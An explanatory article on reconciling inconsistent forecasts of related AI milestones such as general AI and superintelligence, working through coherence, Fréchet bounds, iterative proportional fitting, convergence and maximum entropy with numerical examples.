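# Combining inconsistent probability forecasts of related AI milestones into one joint forecast

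## The problem: separate forecasts that do not fit together

Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern milestones, which are dated yes-or-no events such as "an AI system meets definition D by the end of 2030". Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets usually put a probability on one milestone at a time, but many decisions depend on several together. A ministry that plans retraining for programmers, for example, may need to know whether automated programming will arrive alone or along with much broader automation. This requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of outcomes. Statisticians can build joint distributions from partial information with methods such as iterative proportional fitting and maximum entropy. However, AI forecasts come from different people using different definitions, and they may contradict one another.

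A well-known example comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts and are scored on them. A forum post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, compares three of its questions. Forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI on 14 April 2026 and the first general AI on 26 January 2031, about 57 months later. The third question was about the wait from a weak AGI (artificial general intelligence) to the first superintelligent AI, which they expected to last 25.8 months. The post dates from no earlier than 30 December 2021, when the user casens (2021) opened the third question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. One commenter mentions failed forecasts that Russia would take Kyiv, so the discussion took place after the invasion of February 2022.

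The mismatch persisted. The next table adds two later readings from the page of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, one from early 2025 and one from late October 2025. The October reading is cited as Anthony (2020), after the user who wrote the question. Subtraction gives the fourth column.

| Reading | First weakly general AI | First general AI | Months between the two dates | Forecast on the gap question |
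|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 months |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 57 | 42.2 months |
| Anthony, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 months |

*Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* quotes a writer who found a wider discrepancy between forecasts, which put eleven years between weak and general AI but about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. Someone replied that people had pointed this out at least twice before.

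The questions use different definitions, but the differences do not explain the inconsistency. To count as weakly general, a system must pass a fairly lenient Turing test, reach 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn to explore an old Atari game. General AI requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembling a model car, and scoring high on two benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of programming. The post's author believed that the gap question ended at this same "strong AI". The question's title, however, names superintelligent AI. In the comments under Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Vasco Grilo quotes its definition as an AI that equals or surpasses the best humans at any task humans could perform in 2021, including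 top-level sport and Nobel-winning science. Another commenter there points out that the question takes its starting point, "weak AGI", from the weakly general AI question, so both waits begin at the same event. A superintelligent system would presumably pass the tests for general AI too, so the wait for it should be at least as long as the wait for general AI, but forecasters gave a much shorter one.

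The mismatch is a reason to look closer, but it does not yet prove a contradiction, because it could still have other causes. In October 2025 about 1,700 people had forecast the date of weakly general AI and about 1,800 the date of general AI, but only 332 had forecast the gap between them, and those 332 may hold unusual views. Some forecasts are probably stale, since people forget to update them, as one commenter on the original post remarked. The published figures are also medians, and the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians, even when every forecaster is consistent. This matters most when forecasts are lopsided, and these are very lopsided. In mid-2025 Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 29.9 months, quartiles at 8.2 and 120 months, and 12.1% of the probability beyond 600 months.

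### How panels, tournaments and markets produce a number

A panel is a survey of selected experts, whose answers an analyst condenses into one figure. Earlier analysts of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, averaged the respondents' probabilities. Tom Adamczewski, whose reanalysis Grilo quotes, took medians instead, and his median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He read both figures off curves that he had fitted to each person's answers; no respondent had answered a question about either year. In a tournament, forecasters compete for a score and the organisers combine their entries. Some outcomes will be known too late to score anyone, so for its long-run questions the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the subject of *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters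 for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. In a market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, and the price, as a fraction of that sum, serves as the probability. In the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* the probability was 29% at one point, and a trader who doubted that one system would meet all the criteria put 500 units on NO. Such trades lower the probability.

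Metaculus most resembles a tournament that never ends. Participants submit predictions, and the site combines them into a consensus and scores each person over time, as a notice from the Lifeboat Foundation describes. Nobody buys or sells anything, so it is not a market, although the post that raised the problem calls it one and its commenters talk of traders. Nor is it an expert panel. Even a defender of its track record, in the discussion under *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, grants that most of its forecasters lack expertise in the field. On an exchange, traders can profit from contradictory prices by trading the contracts against each other, which pushes the prices back into line. A Metaculus forecaster who spots contradictory forecasts can only revise her own, a few among hundreds.

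### Two milestones and the vocabulary they need

The rest of the argument uses two milestones with made-up probabilities:

- A: an AI system does a software engineer's whole job by the end of 2030, with P(A) = 0.6.
- B: an AI system meets a published definition of general AI by the end of 2030, with P(B) = 0.3.

Neither milestone implies the other. A system might run software projects from start to finish but be unable to assemble a model car, so it would not meet a definition like the Metaculus one. Another system might pass every test in the definition but fail at the parts of an engineer's job that no test covers, such as finding out over several months what a client needs.

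In probability theory, an event is anything that either happens or does not. Two events, A and B, have four possible combinations: both happen, only A does, only B does, or neither does. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each combination, with none negative and all four adding up to 1. The probability of a single event is called its marginal. P(A), for example, is the probability of "both" plus that of "only A". The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A), or the share of cases with A in which B also happens. Two events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. In that case P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), so if P(A) is 0.6 and P(B) is 0.3, P(A and B) is 0.18.

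Date forecasts can also be expressed as marginal probabilities. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the first general AI would arrive before 13 October 2028 and a 50% chance that it would arrive before June 2033. These forecasts imply a marginal probability between 0.25 and 0.5 for the milestone "general AI by the end of 2030". The gap question is different because its answer depends on how the dates of two arrivals are related. It therefore constrains their joint distribution, and neither date forecast alone can supply that constraint.

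A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution reproduces all of them. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) define this formally: stated probabilities q₁ to qₙ for events E₁ to Eₙ are coherent if some probability measure P satisfies P(Eᵢ) = qᵢ for every i. In their example about tomorrow's weather, the probabilities for "warm and rainy", "cold and rainy" and "rainy" are incoherent if the first two do not add up to the third (assuming every day counts as either warm or cold).

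### Why incoherent numbers are a fault

The classic argument against incoherent probabilities comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s treated a probability as a betting price. Suppose a forecaster calls B 30% likely and "A and B" 35% likely, and will buy or sell, at those prices, tickets that pay €1 if the event happens. A bettor sells her a ticket on "A and B" for €0.35 and buys from her a ticket on B for €0.30, which leaves her €0.05 down. If B does not happen, neither ticket pays, and if both events happen, she collects €1 and pays out €1, so in either case she loses €0.05. If B happens without A, she pays out €1, collects nothing and loses €1.05. She loses in every case, and the bettor needs no knowledge of AI to guarantee it. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti showed that a forecaster is open to one exactly when her probabilities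 are incoherent.

The argument assumes a single person who is willing to bet at all her prices. The Metaculus figures come from crowds that overlap only in part, and no one has offered to bet on them as a package. The arithmetic still applies, however. No way of assigning probabilities to the possible courses of events produces a set of numbers like the forecaster's, so a reader who takes all of them at face value is reasoning from inconsistent premises.

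Coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives every AI milestone a probability of zero may be coherent but badly wrong. Judging accuracy requires outcomes and a scoring rule, and the standard rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who states 0.6 for A scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if A happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not.

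Suppose the forecaster states 0.6 and believes it. Her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she states 0.9 instead, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. A proper scoring rule is any score with this property.

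A forecast of A can't be scored until A happens or 2030 ends. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem, that forecasts can't be compared with the truth until later. But consistency can be checked on the day people make their forecasts, which is much of its appeal for questions about AI in the 2030s and beyond.

### What two marginals leave open

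How much do P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3 reveal about the chance that both milestones arrive by the end of 2030? Write x for P(A and B). The marginals then fix the other three cells:

- only A: 0.6 − x
- only B: 0.3 − x
- neither: 1 − x − (0.6 − x) − (0.3 − x) = 0.1 + x

No cell may be negative. The "only B" cell requires x to be at most 0.3, which also keeps "only A" above zero, and x itself cannot fall below 0. Any value from 0 to 0.3 is therefore possible. For any two events the same steps give

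max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is a rearrangement of a condition that Hess and Levine list for the weather, that P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1. In the running example, the lower bound is 0 because 0.6 and 0.3 add up to less than 1. With marginals of 0.8 and 0.5, the overlap would have to be at least 0.3.

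The table below gives four of the joint distributions that fit. The last column shows the odds ratio, [P(both) × P(neither)] / [P(only A) × P(only B)], which measures dependence. It equals 1 when the milestones are independent and is above 1 when they tend to arrive together.

| P(both) | P(only A) | P(only B) | P(neither) | P(B given A) | P(A or B) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
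| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | infinite |

All four rows agree with both forecasts, but they describe quite different futures. In the first row, the milestones exclude each other, and the chance that neither arrives by the end of 2030 is 10%. In the last row, general AI never comes without automated software engineering, and the chance that neither arrives is 40%. The first row is hard to believe, since progress in AI would presumably help with both, but that is a judgement about the world that can't be derived from the two marginals.

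The first of two difficulties is that the stated marginals fit many joint distributions, so choosing one requires more than the marginals. The number of undetermined probabilities grows quickly with the number of milestones. Two milestones leave one free. Ten milestones have 1,024 combinations of outcomes, and the ten marginals and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 leave 1,013 free.

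The second difficulty is that the stated probabilities may fit no joint distribution at all. Suppose another group of experts estimates P(B | A) = 0.6. This is reasonable on its own, but combined with P(A) = 0.6 it makes P(A and B) equal to 0.36. That exceeds P(B) = 0.3, so the "only B" cell would have to be −0.06. At least one of the three numbers has to change. Lowering P(B | A) to 0.5, raising P(B) to 0.36, or lowering P(A) to 0.5 would each restore coherence, but each implies a different view of who was mistaken. It is also possible that nobody was mistaken, and that the group who gave the conditional used a looser definition of general AI than the group who gave the marginal.

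## Iterative proportional fitting, step by step

The experts who put P(B | A) at 0.6 may have had a consistent set of forecasts. Suppose they gave 30% to both milestones arriving by the end of 2030, 20% to only A, 10% to only B and 40% to neither. Then P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.4 and P(B | A) is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Their conditional would then conflict with the marginals of 0.6 and 0.3 only because those marginals came from another source. A reader may trust that source on the marginals but trust these experts on how the two milestones are related. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) combines the two by starting from a complete joint table, called the seed, and rescaling it until it matches the stated marginals.

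W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed the procedure in 1940 (Fienberg, 1970, *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*) to adjust census tables. A table of, say, age by occupation came from a sample, while the totals for each age group and each occupation came from a full count, and the two differed slightly. The same idea had appeared in 1937 in work on telephone traffic, and researchers in other fields later rediscovered it. It is also called the RAS method and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm (*Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm*, 2025).

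### The two-milestone example

Each step of IPF makes the joint distribution match one stated probability. It multiplies every cell in which the event happens by the ratio of the event's stated probability to its current probability, and every other cell by the same ratio for the event not happening. This usually changes the other marginals, so IPF goes through all the constraints in order, repeatedly. Each full pass is called a cycle.

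P(A) is 0.5 in the seed and its target is 0.6, so the first step multiplies "both" and "only A" by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and "only B" and "neither" by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This moves P(B) from 0.40 to 0.44, further from its target of 0.3. The second step multiplies "both" and "only B" by 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, and the other two cells by 0.7/0.56 = 1.25. P(B) now matches its target, but P(A) has fallen to 0.545. The second cycle repeats both steps with smaller corrections.

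| Stage | P(both) | P(only A) | P(only B) | P(neither) | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Cycle 1, after matching P(A) | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.440 |
| Cycle 1, after matching P(B) | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.400 | 0.545 | 0.300 |
| Cycle 2, after matching P(A) | 0.270 | 0.330 | 0.048 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.318 |
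| Cycle 2, after matching P(B) | 0.255 | 0.339 | 0.045 | 0.361 | 0.593 | 0.300 |
| Limit | 0.256 | 0.344 | 0.044 | 0.356 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

After two cycles every cell is within 0.006 of its final value.

The last row doesn't require any iteration, because the odds ratio never changes along the way. The seed's odds ratio is (0.30 × 0.40)/(0.20 × 0.10) = 6. A step that matches P(A) multiplies "both" and "only A" by some factor r, and "only B" and "neither" by some factor s. The new odds ratio is

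(r × both × s × neither) / (r × only A × s × only B),

and r and s cancel. In a step that matches P(B), the factors pair up differently but cancel in the same way. The limit must therefore have the target marginals and an odds ratio of 6. With x for P(A and B), and the other cells written in terms of x as before, this means

x(0.1 + x) = 6(0.6 − x)(0.3 − x),

which simplifies to 5x² − 5.5x + 1.08 = 0. The roots are about 0.256 and 0.844. The second exceeds P(B), so x is 0.256.

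The result thus takes its dependence from the seed and its marginals from the targets, so the seed's own marginals have no effect. A seed with 6/9 in "both" and 1/9 in each other cell gives P(A) = 0.78, but its odds ratio is also 6, so it leads to the same limit. A seed with 0.25 in every cell has an odds ratio of 1 and leads after one cycle to 0.18, the value for independent milestones.

Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1985) use IPF for this property in *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine*. Their program draws conclusions from several pieces of uncertain evidence, and it keeps the odds ratios between the pieces when new observations change their probabilities. They chose the odds ratio because it does not depend on the marginals, whereas conditional probabilities generally have to change when the marginals do. The experts' P(B | A), for example, falls from 0.6 in the seed to 0.43 in the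 limit. Someone who thinks the experts knew the conditional itself, not just the strength of the association, should enter it as a constraint.

### More milestones and richer constraints

We can add a third milestone, C, in which an AI system equals or surpasses the best humans at every task by the end of 2030. The table now has eight cells, but the rule for a step stays the same. To match P(C) = 0.1, IPF multiplies the four cells in which C happens by 0.1 divided by their current sum, and the other four by 0.9 divided by theirs. IPF can also match a forecaster's probability for a compound event such as "at least one of the three", because that event is a set of seven cells.

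Forecasters may also state a whole table for two milestones, such as the four probabilities for A and B. IPF then multiplies each cell of the large table by the ratio of the stated probability to the current probability of that cell's combination of A and B. *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints* (Loukas and Chung, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features of 100 records and a stated table for each of the three pairs. The seed is uniform, with 1/8 in every cell. The cell in which all three features are absent goes from 0.125 to 0.150 after the first pair, to 0.136 after the second and to 0.145 after the third. Its limit is 0.149, so one cycle reduces the error from 16% to 3%.

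The three tables in that example contain twelve numbers, only six of which are independent, because each feature's marginal appears in two tables. Loukas and Chung note that IPF works despite such redundancy, and that the order of the constraints can change its speed but not its result. An eight-cell table has seven free probabilities, so one remains open even when all three pairs are known. The seed then determines only the three-way association, which is whether the odds ratio of A and B is the same when C happens as when it doesn't.

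A conditional probability fixes the ratio between two cells of the table. If P(B | A) is 0.4, then "both" and "only A" must be in the ratio 4 to 6. When P(A) = 0.6 is also a target, multiplication gives 0.24 for "both" and 0.36 for "only A". The two cells without A split the remaining 0.4 in the seed's ratio of 1 to 4, so they become 0.08 and 0.32. Adding P(B) = 0.3 as a target changes them to 0.06 and 0.34. The three constraints then determine all three free probabilities, so the odds ratio is 3.8 whatever the seed was.

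When a conditional comes without a stated P(A), the table closest to the seed, in the sense of closeness that underlies IPF, also changes P(A). With the experts' seed and P(B | A) = 0.4 as the only constraint, P(A) falls from 0.50 to 0.48, although nobody has expressed a new view of A. This happens because the conditional requires a change only in the futures where A happens, so giving those futures less weight makes the total change smaller. A forecaster who wants to keep P(A) at 0.50 can state it along with the conditional, and probability then moves only between "both" and "only A".

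### Cells that start at zero

Each step only multiplies cells, so a cell that starts at zero stays at zero. A forecaster can therefore impose a logical relation such as "B implies A" by setting the "only B" cell to zero in the seed.

Milestone C provides a larger case. A system that equals the best humans at every task could do a software engineer's job and pass any test of general AI that people can pass, so C implies both A and B. Three of the four cells with C are then impossible, which leaves five cells in all. Suppose the experts split their 0.30 for "both" into 0.10 with C and 0.20 without it, and the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. IPF arrives at:

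- all three: 0.100
- A and B without C: 0.158
- only A: 0.342
- only B: 0.042
- none: 0.358

P(A and B) is now 0.258, slightly more than the 0.256 in the two-milestone table. With three milestones, IPF preserves the odds ratio of A and B among the futures without C, which is 4 in this seed, rather than the ratio of 6 found when C is ignored. Adding a milestone can therefore change probabilities that don't involve it.

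We can handle an order of arrival similarly. The rows of a table can give the period in which general AI arrives (by 2030, 2031 to 2035, later or never), and the columns the period in which superintelligence does. If superintelligence can't come first, the three cells that put it in an earlier period than general AI are zero. With finer periods, the table can also include the Metaculus forecast of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. A median gap of 32.8 months means that, if weak AGI arrives, half of the probability lies in cells where superintelligence follows within 32.8 months, which is a conditional probability like the one above. The method can also use exact dates instead of periods, because *Convergence of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (Ruschendorf, 1995) extended the convergence result to continuous densities.

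Loukas and Chung distinguish structural zeros, for combinations that cannot occur, from sampling zeros, for combinations that could occur but are absent from the data. In the hospital records they analyse, "critical" patients are admitted by definition, so 24 of the 96 cells are structural zeros. A seed for AI milestones could easily contain a sampling zero. Suppose a panel writes 20 scenarios, of which 6 contain both milestones, 6 only A, none only B and 8 neither. Used as a seed, these counts force "only B" to zero and P(A and B) to 0.3, the highest value that the marginals allow. Adding one imaginary scenario to each cell, a correction that Loukas and Chung also apply to their samples, gives an odds ratio of 9 and a P(A and B) of 0.267. The panel may well believe that B without A is unlikely, but 20 scenarios are weak evidence for ruling it out.

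A misplaced zero can also make the targets unreachable. If "only B" is zero, every future with B also has A, so no table can have P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.4. Wang (2026), in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis*, makes the same point with a two-by-two table that has one forbidden cell. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved for tables of any size that positive row and column factors can bring a seed to the target totals if and only if some table with those totals has its zeros in the same cells as the seed.

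### Convergence

Csiszar's paper also contains the main convergence theorem. It measures the distance between tables P and Q by relative entropy, the sum over all cells of P × log(P/Q), which is zero only if the tables are equal. The theorem covers any finite table with linear constraints, which fix a weighted sum of cells. Marginals and pairwise tables are linear constraints, and so is a conditional, because P(B | A) = 0.4 can be written as P(A and B) − 0.4 × P(A) = 0. If at least one joint distribution satisfies all the constraints and is zero wherever the seed is zero, IPF converges to the distribution with the lowest relative entropy to the seed among those that satisfy the constraints. With a uniform seed, this is also the maximum-entropy distribution. Earlier proofs applied only when the seed's probabilities were positive.

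The proof rests on an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. Each step replaces the current table by the closest one that meets the next constraint. For any distribution P that meets every constraint,

distance from P to the old table = distance from P to the new table + distance from the new table to the old one.

Every step therefore brings the table closer to P or leaves it where it was. The steps also shrink towards zero, because their total cannot exceed the original distance. In the running example, the relative entropy of the limit to the current table is 0.068 at the seed, 0.0069 after one cycle and 0.0001 after two. When the inputs contradict each other, no such P exists and the argument fails. IPF then tends to keep returning to the same few tables instead of converging, as Vomlel (2003) observed in *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model*.

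The error in P(A) at the end of successive cycles is 0.055, 0.0066 and 0.00076, so each cycle after the first leaves about 12% of the previous error. *Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling* (He, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Knight that predicts this rate for square tables whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Near the limit, each cycle multiplies the error by the square of the fitted table's second-largest singular value, which measures how strongly rows and columns depend on each other. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) generalises the rate to other row and column totals. For two yes-or-no events, it equals the squared correlation between them, which is 0.114 in the fitted table, close to the observed 12%. Closely related milestones take longer. With a correlation of 0.95, each further decimal place takes about 22 cycles, which is still trivial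 for a small table.

Knight's rate applies only once the table is near its limit. A theorem by He bounds the whole run, and the bound grows with the amount of rescaling the seed needs, so a seed that roughly agrees with the targets saves time. For certain large tables with no zeros, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the number of rows, even though the rate near the limit is good.

IPF converges much more slowly when the targets force a cell to zero that is positive in the seed. Suppose that B implies A and that forecasters give both milestones a probability of 0.5. The "only A" cell must then be zero. If the seed has 1/3 in each of the three permitted cells, the "only A" cell equals 1/(4k + 2) after k cycles, so P(A) is still off by 0.0025 after 100 cycles. The running example had a smaller error after three. Wang proved that the error in such cases always falls at least as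 fast as 1/k, and earlier work had shown that it can fall no faster. Nested AI milestones with equal forecasts are quite plausible, since people often round to the nearest 5 or 10%. Finding the forced zeros first and putting them into the seed avoids the slow convergence. In this example, IPF then finishes in one cycle.

### The growing number of cells

The memory and computation needed for each step are a more serious limit. A table for n yes-or-no milestones has 2ⁿ cells, and plain IPF must store and update all of them. Vaughan and colleagues point out that 20 variables give more than a million cells. Thirty variables give more than a billion. Structural zeros help where milestones are nested. If ten milestones are the same achievement by ten successive deadlines, each implies all the later ones, and only 11 of the 1,024 combinations are possible.

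For milestones that are not nested, the remedy is factorisation, which means writing the joint distribution as a product of small tables. Suppose forecasters state consistent tables for A with B and for B with C, and the seed is uniform. The limit of IPF is then

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B),

so nobody has to store the eight-cell table. This form makes A and C independent once it is known whether B happens. Vomlel shows that if the seed is a product of factors that each involve only the milestones of one stated table, every later table in the procedure is such a product too. A program can then arrange the milestones in overlapping clusters that form a tree, and the work per step is proportional to the total number of cells in the clusters. He expects this to make hundreds or even thousands of variables manageable, provided that the distribution has a compact factorised form.

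How much factorisation reduces the number of cells depends on which milestones the constraints connect. Twenty milestones in a chain, with a stated table for each neighbouring pair, need 19 clusters of four cells, or 76 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Closing the chain into a ring requires 18 clusters of three milestones, with eight cells each, or 144 numbers. If forecasters state a table for every possible pair, all 20 milestones must be in one cluster, so factorisation gives no reduction.

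## What maximum entropy assumes about dependence

The value of 0.256 for P(A and B) relied on a complete table from a group of experts, which is usually unavailable. An analyst who knows only the two marginals will probably start from a uniform seed. That gives the maximum-entropy distribution, in which P(A and B) is 0.18 because the two milestones are treated as independent.

### The optimisation problem

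The Shannon entropy of a joint distribution is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over all cells c of the table. It is zero when one cell holds all the probability and highest when all cells hold the same amount. Maximum entropy means choosing the p(c) that make H as large as possible while the cells add up to 1 and every constraint holds. A stated marginal mₖ is the constraint Σ fₖ(c) p(c) = mₖ, where fₖ(c) is 1 in the cells where event k happens and 0 in the others.

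Loukas and Chung prove that when constraints are consistent, exactly one of the tables that satisfy them has the highest entropy. If two tables shared the highest entropy, their average would also satisfy the constraints and would have a higher entropy than either.

To find the solution, add each constraint to H with a Lagrange multiplier λₖ, use λ₀ for the requirement that the cells sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

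−log p(c) − 1 + λ₀ + Σ λₖ fₖ(c) = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = K × Π exp(λₖ fₖ(c)), with K = exp(λ₀ − 1).

The probability of each cell is thus a constant K times one factor for every stated event that happens in it. With factors a and b for the two milestones, "both" is Kab, "only A" is Ka, "only B" is Kb and "neither" is K. The odds ratio is (Kab × K)/(Ka × Kb) = 1 whatever the marginals are, so A and B are independent. Here K is 0.28, a is 1.5 and b is 3/7, which makes P(A and B) 0.18. With natural logarithms, this table has an entropy of 1.28, compared with 1.22 for the table where P(A and B) is 0.256 and 1.09 for the table where B never happens without A.

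IPF reaches the same table when it starts from a uniform seed. Each rescaling step keeps the table in product form, and the limit has that form too and satisfies the constraints. Because H is concave, any table with both properties has the highest entropy the constraints allow. If the constraints force some cells to zero, tables in product form may only approach the limit, but Vomlel shows that the limit still has the highest entropy.

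With any other seed s, IPF minimises the relative entropy to s instead, and the same derivation gives the same product multiplied by s(c). For a uniform seed over N cells, relative entropy equals log N − H, so minimising it maximises the entropy H.

The independence result holds for any number of milestones if the constraints are single marginals and no milestone implies another. Loukas and Chung give the general rule that every association the constraints neither state nor imply gets an odds ratio of 1. Logical links change the result. Suppose that milestone C, which implies both A and B, again has a probability of 0.1, and that A occurs without C with probability 0.5 and B without C with probability 0.2. Maximum entropy makes A and B independent within the 0.9 where C does not occur, so "A and B without C" gets 0.5 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.11. P(A and B) rises to 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21, although the constraints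 relate A and B only through C.

### Why independence is a poor default for AI milestones

Assuming independence means claiming that if an AI system took over a software engineer's whole job next year, forecasters should leave the probability of general AI by 2030 at exactly 0.3. Few would, because both milestones depend on how fast computing power and investment grow and algorithms improve. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which forecasts AI progress from such inputs, originally put AGI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the model updated with the new data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast for any other milestone that depends on the same inputs would also have moved earlier.

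A small model illustrates the size of the error. Suppose progress until 2030 is either fast or slow, with equal probability. In the fast world, P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.5. In the slow world, they are 0.3 and 0.1. The marginals are still 0.6 and 0.3. Even if A and B are independent within each world, P(A and B) is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.24, and the odds ratio is 3.8.

The gap widens with more milestones. If ten milestones each have a probability of 0.9 in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one, each has a marginal probability of 0.6. The probability that all ten arrive is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, under independence, but 17% in the two-world model. The probability that none arrives is 0.01% under independence and 1.4% in the two-world model. Assuming independence makes these extreme outcomes look nearly impossible, though they are often the ones planners most need to know about.

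Loukas and Chung tested maximum-entropy models on hospital data, where the full joint distribution is known. They fitted models to samples of different sizes from 392,454 emergency records and measured how far each model was from the complete data. Models that used only the frequencies of single features were far off at every sample size. Models with all the pairwise tables came closest for samples below 20,000 records, and models with three-way tables came closest from 20,000 to 340,000. Although structural zeros in these records made some dependence certain in advance, the result suggests that a forecaster with little information about AI milestones should use it first to estimate how pairs of milestones depend on each other.

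### The case for the principle

E. T. Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a rule of inference in 1957. The usual justification is that every other distribution that fits the constraints contains information that nobody supplied. A counting argument makes this more concrete. There are about 800 times as many ways to sort 100 possible futures into 18 in "both", 42 in "only A", 12 in "only B" and 28 in "neither" as into 26, 34, 4 and 36, which is roughly the table with odds ratio 6. Loukas and Chung show that when the number of futures is large, the most common table is always the one with the highest entropy.

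However, the count gives every way of sorting the futures the same weight, as if separate coin tosses decided A and B in each future. Someone who believes AI progress could be fast or slow overall would weight the sortings differently and get a different table. The argument therefore supports 0.18 only for someone who already sees no reason to connect the milestones.

Other defences start from axioms, and Vomlel cites two. John Shore and Rodney Johnson proved in 1980 that four principles single out Shannon entropy as the quantity to maximise, and Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proved in 1990 that maximum entropy is the only inference process that meets certain conditions of independence and consistency. One of Shore and Johnson's principles is that separate information about two independent systems must give the same result whether one handles the systems separately or together. That is reasonable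 for two dice, but applying it to two AI milestones assumes the independence that is in dispute, so the theorem cannot establish it.

Different axioms can also lead to rules other than maximum entropy. In *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, Csiszar shows that a few basic postulates require the rule to minimise some function that acts as a distance from a prior guess. Adding further postulates leads to relative entropy or least squares, depending on which ones a person accepts. The choice between these distances matters when forecasts contradict each other and an analyst has to decide which numbers to change.

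### Dependence on how the outcomes are divided

A uniform seed gives every cell the same weight, so the result depends on how the outcomes are divided into cells. Suppose an analyst with no forecast of C splits "both" into two cells, according to whether C also happens. The five equal cells give "both" twice the weight of each other outcome, so the odds ratio between A and B is 2. If she instead splits "only A" according to whether robotics or reasoning is the remaining obstacle to B, the odds ratio is 0.5.

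| Cells in the uniform seed | Odds ratio of A and B | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| "Only A" divided in two | 0.5 | 0.145 |
| The original four | 1 | 0.180 |
| "Both" divided in two | 2 | 0.213 |

The marginals are the same in all three rows, and the analyst has learned nothing about the world in between.

Defenders of maximum entropy can answer that the analyst should minimise relative entropy from an explicit seed distribution. If the seed gives "both" 0.25, splitting that cell into two of 0.125 does not change the result. This moves the arbitrary choice from the method to the seed, which someone must choose and justify. The same is true of arrival dates, because equal weights on "by 2030", "2031 to 2035", "later" and "never" express a different view from equal weights on a table with a row for every year. The analyst needs a reason for the weights in either case.

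### The Judy Benjamin problem

Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection in 1981 with a story about a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in an area divided equally between Red and Blue territory. Each territory has a headquarters zone and a second zone, and she gives all four a probability of 1/4. Headquarters then tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters zone. Minimising relative entropy lowers her probability for Red from 0.5 to 0.467, even though the message seems to give her no information about whether she is in Red territory.

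The same thing happened in the running example, where P(A) fell from 0.50 to 0.48 when P(B | A) = 0.4 was the only constraint. In general, the new odds on A are the old odds times exp(−d), where d is the relative entropy of the stated conditional distribution from the seed's. Since d is never negative, a single conditional can lower P(A) but never raise it. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) calls this a puzzling feature of maximum entropy and offers an analysis meant to make sense of it.

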